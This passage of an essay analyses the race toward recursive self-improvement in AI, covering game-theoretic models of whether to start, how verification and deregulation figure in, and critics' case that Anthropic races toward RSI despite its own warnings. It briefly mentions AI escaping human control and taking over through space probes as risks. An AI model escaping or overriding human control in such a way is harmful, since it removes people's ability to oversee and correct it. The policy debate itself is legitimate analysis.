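Supporters of racing would object that the game leaves out the harm of being at the mercy of a rival who has RSI when you don't. Suppose this harm lowers your payoff by 1. If r is 3/2 and damage adds up, you then get −2.5 by holding back when your rival starts, and −2 by starting too. Fear of domination can turn a game in which nobody should start into one in which each player does best by copying the other.

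Verification, which Conitzer doesn't discuss, could change the best choice in his flammable-house game. With r at 3/2, holding back is best only if you think the other player is less than one-third likely to start. If inspectors could reduce that chance to 10%, holding back would be the better choice. With r at 10, holding back is best unless you are more than 90% sure that the other player will start. People who think RSI is extremely dangerous therefore need less trust in their rivals to justify holding back.

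Inspections alone don't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because you gain by starting even if you know the other player is holding back. When r is 3/4, starting gets you 1/4 instead of 0. But if the other player notices and starts too, you both end up with −1/2. So verification works in this case if the other player can respond in time, or if the penalty for starting is more than 1/4.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an extreme form of verification, in which two programs can read each other's code and cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. People can't read each other's intentions this directly, so they rely on contracts, treaties and audits, which take more resources.

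Inspectors can't tell the players what r is. A company that puts r at 1/4 has no reason to want an agreement, however well inspectors could enforce it. At the October event, Conitzer's group listed conditions for going ahead with RSI, ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining completely different outcomes.

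### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

Governments that believe they must win may also remove rules that slow their own companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it weakens safety rules at home and reduces international agreements to declarations without force. When every country reasons this way, their attempts to get ahead leave them all less secure.

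Several decisions fit this account:

- In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to US leadership in AI, days after he had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety.
- At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, though China signed it.
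- In March OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.
- In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

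The ban never became law, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California passed SB 53 two months later. So talk of a race doesn't always defeat regulation, even in the country where it is loudest. Some of these decisions may also have had other causes. Vance's warning, for example, was about harm to an industry, which politicians worry about even when there is no foreign rival.

The clearest case came in May 2026, when Trump cited the US lead over China in declining to sign an order on frontier models. His refusal in September to work with Xi on governing AI supports the claim about treaties. But the two governments did agree to talk about AI's risks, so the race has limited their cooperation without ending it.

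The security argument for deregulation is that a rival could use a lead in AI for spying, propaganda and war, which would be worse than the risks of lighter rules. Abiri answers that building faster doesn't produce a lasting lead. The gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for a temporary advantage.

The same figures can support the opposite view. A country with a three-month lead loses it by spending four months on extra tests. And if RSI accelerates research, a small lead at the right moment could grow into a large one.

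Abiri also argues that good rules needn't slow companies down. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. However, much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That research is a reasonable guide to the effects of rules on testing and reporting, but a poor guide to the effects of a limit on the speed of AI development, which is meant to cause delay.

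The security argument doesn't justify removing rules in general. A country that wants to keep its lead has good reason to make companies protect their models from theft. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could also make a biological attack harder without delaying any AI model.

### The case against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

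According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Both safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed it.

The signatories can't all have the same complaint. Futurism reported that Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed, had responded to Anthropic's June warning about recursive self-improvement by saying the company had shown only faster coding, which would "probably not end the world". Other signatories think the warning is true and that Anthropic is ignoring it. Some of them run AI companies, so the charge of self-interest could apply to them too.

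In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic's executives of "wear[ing] two faces" by warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to investors that it gives them an advantage. The institute cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". It also quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

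Some of this was public. Anthropic published its weaker safety policy, and anyone can read what its prospectus says about recursive self-improvement. But the warnings would conflict with the business plan even if all of it had been public.

The company's answer is that how people build AI matters as much as whether they do. In his November essay, which doesn't mention the statement, Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and examine their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported a similar point from him 11 days earlier, on the day the shares began trading, when he said that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning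 dogs IPO push* reported that a spokesperson had called in September for a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases.

This explains why a careful company might build AI, but not why it should try to reach RSI first. A company close behind the leader can still set an example in a race to the top. Amodei could reply that investors won't fund a company in second place, but then commercial pressure is driving the decision, as the critics say.

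Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf, who studies politics and technology, writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale later raised $81.3 billion. Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits it already has.

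Karpf is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Banks have similar supervisors, but only because governments require them. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work alongside will eventually apply to work for the company. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

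METR's record partly counters Karpf's objection, because METR has criticised Anthropic and took no payment for its inspection. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, which a regulator with legal powers might not have allowed. In November Amodei asked Congress to give evaluators a legal role, which would meet much of the objection if the law gave them real power.

Self-interest alone is a weak test of Anthropic's position, because critics can find it in almost anything the company does: racing makes money, and a freeze would lock in its lead. Its response to rules that go against its interests is more informative, and that record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic wouldn't back California's SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while its main rivals opposed the bill.

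Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI now and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Anthropic is still working towards full RSI, although it has asked for a law to prevent it. In Conitzer's flammable-house game, continuing this work is reasonable only if the company is confident enough that a rival would start anyway. The more seriously Anthropic takes its own warnings, the more confident it would have to be.
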